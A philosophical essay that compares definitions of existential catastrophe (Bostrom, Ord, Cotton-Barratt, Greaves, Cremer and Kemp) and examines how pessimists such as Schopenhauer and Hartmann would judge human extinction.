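A descriptive definition can still reflect someone's values, because someone chooses what it describes. Bostrom makes technological maturity the standard because a mature civilisation could produce outcomes of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Such a civilisation could also produce astronomical numbers of miserable lives. Greaves explains that such definitions arise when a writer replaces an evaluative definition with a description that picks out the important cases, given the writer's own beliefs about facts and values. People with different beliefs may find that the description doesn't match what they think is good or bad.

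The contented society that never leaves Earth is an obvious mismatch. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post on an effective altruism forum, also objects to calling such a history a catastrophe. Arepo adds that if everyone came to reject the total view, that would also count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours the total view, but does not want it built into the terminology.

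Under the 2013 classes, how these people's history is classified depends on when they stop. If they stop before reaching technological maturity, it is permanent stagnation, whatever anyone thinks of it. If they reach maturity and then decide not to expand, it is a flawed realisation only if they have missed most of the value they could have achieved, and on a person-affecting view they may have missed very little. The descriptive class, permanent stagnation, therefore leaves less room for different values than the evaluative class, flawed realisation, which allows disagreement about what was worth achieving.

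*Endgame Philosophy* makes a similar complaint about maxipok. A humanity that stayed much as it is would not count as an "okay" outcome, although the word sounds undemanding. The chapter cites the Palaeolithic cave paintings at Lascaux, which still move people, as evidence that technology is not the only measure of human achievement. Bostrom could agree about the paintings and reply that a mature civilisation would have room for vastly more art, and more of everything else. That reply will persuade people who think more is better, but that view is the one in dispute.

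"Potential" is just as hard to define without taking sides. Torres notes that a transhumanist might measure it by growth in productivity and intelligence, while an anarcho-primitivist might hold that humanity will fulfil its potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres concludes that no facts could settle the dispute. The disagreement alone does not prove this, since one side may be wrong. But researchers who need to decide whether a particular collapse would be an existential catastrophe cannot wait for moral philosophers to work out which side that is.

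Cremer and Kemp see a single outlook behind these choices, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, roughly the view that we may be morally required to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the very distant future. They argue that defining risk by lost value ties the field to the values of a particular group, in this case a small one with powerful supporters.

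Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the outlook is rare is uneven. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians are presumably a smaller minority. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey describes only people who had joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would accept its ideas. They also accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They worry that scholars who hold one unusual view already advise governments about risks that everyone shares.

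### Separating extinction from its ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject so that "extinction ethics" would ask whether human extinction is good or bad, and "existential ethics" would compare different forms of society. Other researchers would study what causes global catastrophes, and how much these catastrophes and other factors add to the probability of human extinction. They could do this without waiting for agreement in ethics. The division would also prevent journalists from making the common mistake of reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

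Cremer and Kemp argue that definitions based on lost value are a poor basis for measurement because they do not specify how great the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. Two researchers with the same evidence could therefore classify an event differently. Vaguer wording makes this worse. Ord refers to humanity's long-term potential, but wants humanity to reach safety before reflecting at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether something is safe before knowing what it is. They give Bostrom some credit for making his commitment to technological maturity explicit, so that readers can see it and reject it.

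The separation works well for estimating probabilities, since whether a virus could kill everyone does not depend on whether that would be bad, but less well for deciding how to respond. Cremer and Kemp mention Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes might require ubiquitous surveillance, which could help an authoritarian state. To judge whether the protection is worth the danger, people need a view about how bad extinction and life under such a state would be. Cremer and Kemp agree that some debate about ethics is necessary at this stage.

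They also suggest that most people would agree extinction is an outcome to avoid, even if they disagree about humanity's potential. But this agreement may be narrower than it looks. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, one of the philosophers they cite, thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of people from being born. A pessimist could share this objection to the process of going extinct, since it gives no reason to regret an empty world after a painless end.

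Even a plain definition of extinction must specify who has to survive. Cremer and Kemp prefer to study *Homo sapiens*, because scientists can observe the species and ask its living members what they want. But the species could disappear by evolving into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic one, a difficulty for this approach that Torres calls the Problem of Good Extinction.

The broad usage avoids this problem but faces the opposite one, the Problem of Bad Extinction. In Torres's example, engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. It makes many copies of itself, which soon become superintelligent, kill all humans, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, so the murder of eight billion people would be an atrocity but not an existential catastrophe. The 2013 definition gives the same result, because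 the copies count as "humanity" and reach technological maturity, and their future need not be flawed if they achieve most of the value available.

Torres tentatively proposes to define the victims as our current population or any future population "that we care about". This handles both examples, but only by making the definition depend on who "we" are, which brings back the disagreement about values. It is also unclear how the definition applies to pessimists, who may care deeply about future people and for that reason hope that none will exist.

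Torres also asked whether intelligent life would have survived if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. Bostrom had already addressed this in a note to the 2013 paper, where he defined "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

Cremer and Kemp would let some researchers study only extinction, but *Endgame Philosophy* calls for a wider concept. Bostrom classes genocide as a local disaster. The chapter objects that people who commit genocide want to permanently change the human condition by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, which resembles a permanent loss of potential. It also criticises Bostrom's claim that scholars neglect human extinction. He had found fewer than 50 papers on human extinction in the Scopus database, compared with 900 on dung beetles. A search in March 2020 found 7,166 papers on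 genocide.

Those papers are a good reason for people who study extinction to read more widely, but a weaker reason to change the definition. A genocide would already count as an existential catastrophe if it prevented humanity as a whole from reaching most of its potential. If it did not, the dispute is mainly about how to use the word "existential", and the victims' suffering is just as terrible under either usage. The complaint is stronger against maxipok, which gives no weight to preventing a genocide unless doing so also makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

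Arepo would rather drop the category of existential catastrophe, partly because such a catastrophe need not have anything to do with existence. A civilisation could last as long as the universe and still have suffered an existential catastrophe if its people had far less welfare than they might have had. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint about the name, but suggests that "existential" could refer to the existence of a flourishing future. Arepo prefers to ask separately how much life there will be and how good it will be. Separating these questions would help with the survival assumption, because on the total view more life is an improvement only if its average quality is above zero.

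Commenting on the post, a reader called Fai adds that the terms "humanity" and "future people" draw attention away from animals. Another commenter replies by citing Ord's explanation that he does not mean only humans count. Fai answers that many readers never see such explanations, and compares "humanity" with "mankind", which people gave up because it seemed to leave out women. The comparison is apt because a future with contented humans and billions of suffering animals might be worse than an empty one, and a reader who thinks only of "future people" could easily miss this.

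### Whether description helps people who disagree

Greaves accepts that premature extinction is a useful concept but thinks it is too narrow to replace existential catastrophe, because it leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery. She points out that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad will probably still want a term for the worst of these futures. People who disagree about how bad extinction would be might all give high priority to preventing a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, a danger that a field studying only extinction would omit.

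Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, and she considers two. The first is that scientists often avoid evaluative language, so a descriptive term might make existential risk easier for them to discuss. Greaves replies that the term can remain evaluative and still lead people to commission more neutral studies of particular events, such as studies of how artificial intelligence might make a regime permanent. Her position is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, except that she keeps the concept they would split into parts.

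The other possible advantage is that people with different values could use a descriptive term in the same way. Suppose a pessimist and a total utilitarian who expects a happy future are discussing an asteroid that would kill everyone. With a descriptive definition, they agree that the impact would be an existential catastrophe but disagree about whether it would be bad. If the definition is evaluative, they disagree about whether the impact would be an existential catastrophe, although they agree that such catastrophes are bad. Greaves thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion.

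She is right that the disagreement is equally deep in both cases. But the descriptive version has a practical advantage, because the utilitarian cannot win the argument by appealing to the meaning of the term. This advantage depends on both of them remembering that a "catastrophe" may be good. The word "premature" also suggests that something ended before it should have. In a note, Bostrom offers "early" extinction as an alternative, which is the better term to use with a pessimist.

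## Definitions by lost potential and lost expected value

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens to destroy that potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition named early extinction as well as lost potential. Ord omits extinction as redundant, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. His definition therefore depends on what "potential" means. The most precise definition in the literature replaces potential with expected value, and under that definition extinction is an existential catastrophe only if the future would be worth having.

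### Ord's types of catastrophe

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent. Extinction permanently leaves the world without humans, and an unrecoverable collapse permanently leaves it without civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gives the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers for ever. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form that *The Precipice* describes as having "little or no value".

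Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement, but people cannot coordinate to get out of it. This might happen if economic competition forced every country to work its citizens harder and harder. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Ord's "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules the whole Earth and enslaves people. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants want the arrangement. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a Convergence Analysis essay that collects Ord's remarks on his definition, quotes several examples of this last type. In one, a single fundamentalist religion rules for ever. In another, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines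 are.

Ord counts desired dystopias as existential catastrophes, even though their inhabitants have the world they want. He therefore cannot measure harm by people's own aspirations, as Bostrom did in his 2002 grid, and needs a standard of value that an entire population can get wrong. He also holds that locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but may lose a great deal later.

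The analogy between humanity and a child denied schooling may not hold on a person-affecting view. The child is worse off because the same child would have had a better life with schooling. But if humanity stays as it is, most of the people who would have lived richer lives never exist, so there may be nobody who is worse off.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return. If this century's greenhouse gas emissions made a collapse in a later century unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would happen this century, perhaps without anyone noticing. He leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that most of our potential has gone and "very little remains". Convergence Analysis would prefer a definition that refers to "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, so that readers do not think the destruction has to be complete.

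### What "potential" could mean

In a podcast interview about *The Precipice*, Ord describes potential as the set of all futures that humanity could bring about through its collective choices. Extinction reduces this set to a single future, in which humans have no more choices to make. Ord deliberately does not define how the futures open to us determine our potential.

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari points out that the set of possible futures includes some with genocides, wars and many years of mass suffering. If extinction is bad because we lose the whole set, it is bad partly because we lose these terrible futures, which is absurd. She suggests that Ord could either count only good futures as part of our potential or say that extinction is bad because it prevents the particular kind of future in which humanity fulfils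 its positive potential.

In the same interview, Ord later identifies potential with the value of the best worlds we could realistically achieve, which has much the same effect as Maheshwari's first repair. However, this biases the definition towards survival. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 99 per cent chance of one worth −100. Extinction would destroy much potential because the best future is worth 100, even though the expected value of surviving is −98. Extinction would destroy no potential only if even the best achievable future were no better than an empty one, as Schopenhauer might say. Someone who thinks a good future is possible but very unlikely would have to call extinction an existential catastrophe even while preferring it.

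Ord is open about his optimism. He points out that lifespans have more than doubled in the past 200 years and that most people can now read and have escaped extreme poverty. He says he "wouldn't be that concerned about existential risk" if the trends had pointed to an inevitably dreary future with hardly any value. His concern therefore depends on the survival assumption. But his remark doesn't show how he would measure potential when good and bad futures are both possible, because in an inevitably dreary world the best future and the expected one have almost the same value.

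The word "potential" also suggests a young person with a life ahead. Ord says that if humanity lasts a million years, as a typical species does, it is a fifth of the way through its life, like an adolescent. Maheshwari reports the philosopher James Lenman's doubt about such comparisons, which is that today is humanity's childhood if it lasts another million years, but its old age if it ends tomorrow. She imagines Ord replying that humanity's goal is to achieve its full potential, and that it is still far from doing so. But that reply depends on there being something humanity ought to become, and Maheshwari asks how anyone could tell when it had succeeded, or whether it already has.

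Greaves has a different objection to measuring potential by the best possible future, which is that hardly any event makes a good future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Ord's wording excludes such possibilities as unrealistic, but Greaves replies that "unrealistic" here can only mean "very improbable", so the definition has to involve probabilities.

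Her main example is a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, though people have a small but realistic chance, about 1 per cent, of overthrowing it. The best available future is therefore as good as it was before the takeover, so by this measure humanity has lost no potential. Yet the takeover is the sort of event that "existential catastrophe" is supposed to cover.

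In a note, Ord considers measuring potential by how well the future would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too. She argues that many of the feared scenarios, including permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because people will not follow anything like the best course, and assuming that they will ignores this. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that using the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

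### Expected value, and catastrophes in reverse

Ord had helped develop such a definition five years before his book. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) starts with an example in which an inescapable regime rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes agriculture impossible and the last humans die. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the regime had done most of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the regime's takeover as the catastrophe.

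Cotton-Barratt and Ord next suppose that people have a slight chance of escaping the takeover. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we have the same reasons to prevent. If it is one, and people do escape, the supposedly permanent loss of potential was temporary. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

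Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing on balance, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1, so it is a catastrophe even if people later escape. If the regime then closes the only way out, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of what was left. The second loss is one ninety-ninth the size of the first. A definition based on the fraction of expected value lost can therefore put a small loss in the same class as a much larger one, if little expected value was left beforehand.

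If people escape instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope". They think the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and that the rise of multicellular life and the rise of intelligence may have been others. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and, among possible future examples, the settlement of space.

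One event can be a eucatastrophe while its failure to happen is a catastrophe. To adapt a model of Greaves's, suppose that the future is worth 100 if humanity makes some crucial transition and 5 if it does not, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is 52.5. Success would raise it by 47.5 and failure would lower it by the same amount, a change of about 90 per cent. Work that makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If success were already 99 per cent likely, the expected value would be 99.05. Failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would add less than one unit because it was already almost certain.

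These labels depend on whether the future is good. Suppose the future has an expected value of −100 and an empty world is worth 0. Painless extinction would then raise expected value by 100, so it would fit the definition of an existential eucatastrophe. A pessimist might also regard the origin of life as the first great catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not discuss such cases, but their definition of "value" allows them.

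### Value after the event or expected value before it

Greaves first considers a definition based instead on actual loss, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, nobody could be certain at the time that a dictatorship was an existential catastrophe, because it might still collapse. But people could estimate the probability that it was one, and could reduce the probability of such a catastrophe by making a takeover less likely.

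The difficulty with this definition is that it can count a trivial act as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help someone across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent totalitarian regime. Helping was then an existential catastrophe, because it led to the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange". It would not follow that anyone should spend money to prevent such help, because not helping was just as likely to lead to disaster.

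Requiring that the harm be part of the event itself would exclude the road crossing, because the regime is only a remote effect of the crossing, whereas deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. But this would also exclude the standard examples, since most of the loss from extinction or permanent tyranny comes in the ages that follow. Another option is to count only losses that were reasonably predictable, but Greaves thinks it is then more natural to define existential catastrophe by expected value.

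Expected value requires probabilities, and people disagree about those. An evaluator could use her own degrees of belief, even if they are irrational. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, whether or not she has worked them out. These differ between people and change over time because people's evidence does.

To find out whether an event would lower expected value, one has to start from the existing probabilities and calculate how they would differ supposing that the event occurs. Waiting for the probabilities to change would not work, because if everyone dies, nobody is left whose evidence could support a lower estimate. A permanent dictatorship might also give its subjects strong reasons to expect its fall.

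### The secret lock-in

Greaves uses an example to distinguish two ways of making this calculation. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably expect it to succeed, but only the regime's inner circle knows that advanced artificial intelligence has made the regime permanent. Other people might later find compelling evidence of this. The catastrophe seems to have happened when the regime took over, and the discovery only revealed it.

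Conditioning, the standard way of updating probabilities, gives a different answer. Conditioning on an event means working out what one should believe on learning that it has happened. Suppose that before the discovery the regime has a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, given people's evidence, and that the future is worth 5 if it is permanent and 100 if it is not. The future's expected value is then 90.5. After the discovery, people's evidence makes permanence almost certain, and the expected value falls to close to 5. By this calculation the discovery removes about 94 per cent of the future's expected value, so it is itself an existential catastrophe.

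Counterfactual imaging avoids this result. Imaging on an event means working out what would be the case if it happened, leaving unchanged everything it would not affect. A low barometer reading makes it reasonable to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down would not make a storm more likely. Similarly, finding documents about the regime does not make the regime permanent. Imaging adds the discovery to each possible situation without changing that situation's probability. There is still a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent and the documents are accurate, and a 90 per cent chance that the regime is not permanent and the documents are misleading. Expected value stays at 90.5, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Imaging on a takeover does lower expected value, because takeovers cause the harm.

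Greaves thinks this makes little practical difference. Even if the discovery counted as a catastrophe, there would be no sensible way to prevent it, since avoiding bad news about the regime would also mean avoiding good news.

Greaves's approach has an awkward consequence for known events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone knew it at once. By 2023 people's probabilities already reflect the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them, and the takeover seems not to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence people had beforehand. She also notes that philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about how facts scientists already know can support a new theory.

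Objective chances would avoid both problems, because a regime's chance of lasting can be close to 1 whatever anyone believes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. But if the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the chance of whatever actually happens was always 1 at that level, so no event could change it. The definition would have to use chances from some broader description of the world, such as the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy estimated at between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this could work, but prefers evidential probabilities because it is unclear which level of description to choose.

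### Greaves's formula when the future is not good

On the definition Greaves prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. (She includes permanence to exclude a vast but short-lived burst of suffering.) To make "a large fraction" precise, she compares the event with immediate, painless extinction. Apart from permanence, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

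E[V] − E[V after C] > a(E[V] − E[V after X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, X is immediate painless extinction, and a is a large fraction below 1. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. "After" means after imaging on the event. The left side is the loss that C would cause, and the right side is a times the loss that extinction would cause.

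The formula uses only differences in value, so the choice of zero point does not matter. It also includes the value of whatever would happen without us. Convergence Analysis observed in a later essay on Ord's definition that the destruction of humanity's potential might not be bad at all if other moral agents would make good use of our part of the universe. If they would do as well with it as we would, E[V after X] equals E[V], so extinction is not an existential catastrophe under Greaves's formula.

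The following figures are calculated from the formula, with the value of extinction set to 0 and a set to 0.9. They do not come from Greaves.

| Expected value of the future | Loss an event must exceed | Is extinction a catastrophe? | Is an uneventful day a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | Yes (loss of 100) | No (loss of 0) |
| 0 | 0 | No (loss of 0) | No (loss of 0) |
| −10 | −9 | No (loss of −10) | Yes (loss of 0) |

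If the future is worth 100, the formula gives sensible answers. A totalitarian lock-in that leaves a future worth 5 causes a loss of 95 and is a catastrophe. It is still a catastrophe if there is a 1 per cent chance of escaping and regaining the full 100, because the expected value is then only 5.95. A world of torment worth −50 causes a loss of 150, which is worse than the loss of 100 from extinction.

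If the future is worth 0, extinction causes no loss and is not a catastrophe, but any other event that makes the future even slightly worse, such as by lowering its value from 0 to −0.001, is one.

If the future is worth −10, extinction is an improvement, and its loss under the formula is −10. This does not exceed the threshold of −9, so extinction is not a catastrophe. But an uneventful day, which changes nothing, counts as a catastrophe because its loss of 0 is greater than −9. A reform that raised the value of the future from −10 to −5 would also count as a catastrophe, despite being an improvement, because its loss would be −5.

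The verbal definition does not have this absurd result, because an uneventful day causes no loss. But it gives little guidance on what counts as a large fraction of a negative amount.

Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that her definitions pick out very bad events only if that is so. Otherwise they need a different benchmark. She doesn't choose one, because the right choice probably depends on why extinction is not so bad. In a note, she gives the example of someone who thinks that humans do too much harm to other animals, and who could take the value of human lives alone as the benchmark. If human lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals −110, the whole future is worth −10, but a catastrophe would have to cause a loss of more than 90. An uneventful day would then not qualify, while a tyranny that lowered the total to −150 would,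 since that is a loss of 140.

This would not help a pessimist who thinks human lives are themselves bad. They could set the threshold at a fixed amount of harm, but would then need another way to decide how much harm is enough.

### Preventing extinction and preventing existential catastrophe

The formula counts extinction as a catastrophe exactly when the future's expected value is greater than extinction's. If extinction has a value of 0, the condition is E[V] > a × E[V], which holds only if E[V] is positive, because a is less than 1. Counting extinction as a catastrophe therefore requires the strong version of the survival assumption, applied to what we can expect on our evidence. The weak version, that survival is not worse, is not enough, because a future with an expected value of 0 is consistent with it but fails the condition.

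Under a definition of this kind, preventing an existential catastrophe is good by definition as long as the benchmark works, because the term covers only events that make things much worse. Preventing extinction, however, is good only if the survival assumption holds, leaving aside the deaths and suffering involved in going extinct, which Greaves removes from the comparison by making X painless. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, extinction before technological maturity is always an existential catastrophe, but whether preventing an existential catastrophe is good is an open question.

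Neither definition by itself shows that preventing extinction is enormously important, because that conclusion also requires a reason to think that the future will be good. People can miss this if they combine the two definitions without noticing. They might argue that existential catastrophes are terrible by definition and that extinction is the standard example of one, so preventing extinction must be enormously important. The first premise is true if we define the term by lost value, but the second is true by definition only if we use Bostrom's description.

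Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when one means extinction, to avoid jargon. The plainer term has another advantage, because people can agree on the size of an extinction risk even if they disagree about whether survival would be good.

Even when the future is good, preventing an existential catastrophe can do more harm than good if the means of preventing it make the future less valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, describes a choice whether to form a strong world government. The government would reduce the chance that terrorists kill everyone with biological weapons from 1 per cent to 0, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule,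 forming the government is still the better choice, because a loss of 5 per cent is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

In that example, everyone knows that the future is worth having. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we appear to be largely or even completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value. If so, we do not know whether extinction would be a catastrophe under Greaves's formula, because that depends on whether the future would be good or bad.

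## Schopenhauer and Hartmann: the pessimist case for non-existence

Arthur Schopenhauer and his successor Eduard von Hartmann thought it better never to exist. In the version of the Greek legend that Plutarch took from a lost work of Aristotle, Silenus told King Midas that it is best never to have been born and next best to die soon. Schopenhauer quoted similar lines from Sophocles. If he and Hartmann are right, the future that extinction would prevent has negative value. Yet both rejected suicide, and their reasons affect what a pessimist should think about an asteroid or a nuclear war.

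### Schopenhauer's argument from striving

In *The World as Will and Representation* (1819, with a second volume in 1844), Schopenhauer argues that the inner nature of everything is will, a blind striving with no final goal. He thinks people know this striving directly from their own desires, and that it also underlies the growth of plants and the pull of gravity. In his view, conscious beings suffer from it, and they suffer more the more they understand, so insects suffer a little, vertebrates more, and human beings most.

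Schopenhauer argues that people strive because they lack something or are discontented with their condition, and they suffer for as long as the lack lasts. When they get what they wanted, the desire ends and the pleasure soon ends with it. Usually a new desire takes its place. If none does, they become bored, so life swings "like a pendulum" between pain and boredom. Schopenhauer considers boredom a serious evil, and he mentions that the boredom of solitary confinement in Philadelphia's prisons had driven some prisoners to suicide.

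The argument depends heavily on Schopenhauer's claim that happiness is negative, meaning that it is only the end of a pain or a want. As evidence, he says that we feel hunger but stop noticing the food once we have swallowed it, and that we seldom appreciate health, youth and freedom until we have lost them. He adds that time passes slowly when we are in pain and quickly when we are enjoying ourselves. He concludes that we are happiest when we notice our existence least, and that it would therefore be better not to exist.

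If pleasure only removes a lack, the best condition anyone can reach has zero value, and every unsatisfied desire has negative value. A life with 20,000 contented days and one day of toothache is then worse than no life, because the contented days add no value to offset the toothache. Any future that contained suffering would likewise be worse than an empty one, however advanced its inhabitants were. Even the weak version of the survival assumption, that survival is not worse than extinction, would be false.

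Schopenhauer has another argument that does not require happiness to be negative. He thinks it unnecessary to ask whether the world contains more good than evil, because the existence of any evil settles the matter. He argues that the happiness of a thousand people cannot undo the agony of one, just as my present well-being cannot undo my past suffering. Later happiness does not erase earlier pain, but people who add up welfare claim only that a life or a world can be worth having in spite of the pain in it. Schopenhauer needs a further reason to deny this.

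### Why Schopenhauer rejects suicide

Schopenhauer admits that if suicide offered complete annihilation, we should choose it without hesitation, but he denies that it does. In his view, an individual is only an appearance of the will, so death removes the individual and leaves the will unchanged, as a rainbow remains while its drops are replaced. He also thinks that people who kill themselves still want life and object only to its conditions. He compares them to a patient who stops a painful operation that would have cured him.

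Schopenhauer's cure is to renounce the will. He considers the boundary between oneself and others an illusion, because the same will is present in everyone. Most people treat that boundary as absolute. Those who partly see through the illusion become just and compassionate. Those who see through it completely feel all the suffering in the world as their own, turn away from life and stop desiring anything. They give up sex, and then possessions and comfort.

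If everyone became chaste, humanity would die out. Schopenhauer expected the animals and the rest of the world to vanish as well, since he believed no object can exist without a subject who perceives it. *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe*, an article in The Conversation, describes him as probably the first person to advocate human extinction solely to remove suffering. That is a little misleading, because he recommended renunciation and regarded extinction as its consequence. He did not think dying out in some other way would achieve the same result. In his view, parents who prevented conception, or killed newborn children to spare them the misery of life, would make the same mistake as someone who commits suicide, because physical force can destroy only appearances of the will, and it takes knowledge to end the will itself.

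### Hartmann's balance of pleasure and pain

Hartmann, in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), also concluded that the world is worse than no world, but he rejected much of Schopenhauer's argument. He pointed out that good food, art and science can please people who were not suffering from the lack of them. He thought that in such cases the same thing arouses a desire and satisfies it at once, so the desire has no time to hurt. He also rejected the claim that no amount of pleasure can make up for a pain. He thought pleasures and pains are like positive and negative numbers, and the value of the world depends on their sum.

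Hartmann gives four reasons to expect pain to outweigh pleasure. Strong feelings tire the nerves, which makes a long pleasure fade and a long pain harder to bear. Most pleasures consist in relief, and relief is usually smaller than the pain before it (nobody would agree to be stretched on a rack to enjoy being released). People hardly notice the desires they satisfy routinely, but they always notice frustration. Finally, satisfaction lasts little more than a moment, while people nearly always want something.

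Hartmann's conclusion that pleasure could not outweigh pain in any possible world does not follow from his four points. They are reasons why a typical pleasure might add less to the total than a typical pain takes away, but they do not rule out a life with many pleasures and few pains. If each pain counted as −3 and each pleasure as +1, a life with four pleasures for every pain would still be good on balance.

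### The three illusions

Hartmann describes history as the gradual loss of three illusions about happiness, each of which he associates with a stage of a person's life. In the ancient world, as in childhood, people believed that they could be happy in their present lives. In the Middle Ages, as in youth, they expected to be happy after death. In modern times, as in adulthood, they expect humanity to become happy at some later stage of the world's development.

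Hartmann thinks that this last hope will fail because progress makes people more intelligent, and intelligence destroys the false beliefs that much of their enjoyment depends on. For example, he claims that when the masses were ten times poorer, they endured their poverty because they thought God had sent it. Now that they understand their situation better, they realise that each reduction in poverty only makes them less miserable and never brings them positive happiness. This is a bold generalisation from a single case, and he does not consider that the same understanding might help people to abolish poverty.

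If Hartmann is right, two of Bostrom's categories, crunches and shrieks, would not be disasters, since they are disasters only if humanity could have had a better future. On Hartmann's account, posthumans would be more miserable than we are because they would be more intelligent, so a contented society that stopped developing would be better off than its posthuman successors would have been.

### A collective end to existence

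Hartmann nevertheless dreaded stagnation. In the chapter reprinted by Ethics of Suicide, an online archive of writings on the subject, he dismisses both suicide and asceticism as selfish. He thinks a person who escapes life in either way deserves no more admiration than someone who has a tooth pulled to avoid years of toothache, and also neglects duties to family and society. He argues that the escape also does nothing for the world, because even if all of humanity died out through chastity, the Unconscious (his name for the single reality behind all things, which combines will with reason) would produce another humanlike species at the next opportunity, and the misery would start again.

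The only real remedy, he argues, is for the will as a whole to stop willing. He thinks that human beings might achieve this under three conditions:

- Humanity must contain most of the spirit, or active will, in the universe.
- People must understand the misery of existence so well that they long for the peace of not existing.
- Communication between peoples must be good enough for them to make a single decision at the same moment.

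They would then cease to will, and since the universe exists only because the will sustains it, the universe would disappear.

Hartmann wanted the whole universe to end, and in his sketch it would vanish "at a stroke". He describes no weapon, and the technical advances he asks for at this point would improve communication. The article in The Conversation pictures a shockwave of euthanasia spreading outwards from the Earth, which Hartmann does not describe. He also asks readers not to take his sketch as a prediction.

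Until then, Hartmann wants people to have children, work and contribute to progress, because only a more developed humanity could make the decision. If whole nations took up asceticism, they would halt development and prolong the misery. For Hartmann, then, humanity's potential is to become capable of ending the world. Permanent stagnation would prevent this, so it would be as disastrous for him as for Bostrom, but for the opposite reason. Our premature extinction would also be a setback, although Hartmann allows that a later species on Earth, or beings on some distant planet, might succeed in our place.

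### Mainländer and Zapffe

In *Aniquilación y extinción*, Gamez (2026) warns against attributing one pessimist's conclusions to another, and argues that Hartmann, Philipp Mainländer and the contemporary German writer Ulrich Horstmann start from the same judgement about existence but differ considerably about redemption. Mainländer's *Philosophy of Redemption* (1876) removes Schopenhauer's main objection to suicide. For Mainländer, each individual is a separate will, and death destroys it completely. No common will survives to start again, so a single person can escape existence without waiting for the rest of humanity. He recommended chastity and refused to condemn suicide. He also thought that the universe began when a God who wished not to exist broke apart into the world, and that it was already on its way to non-existence.

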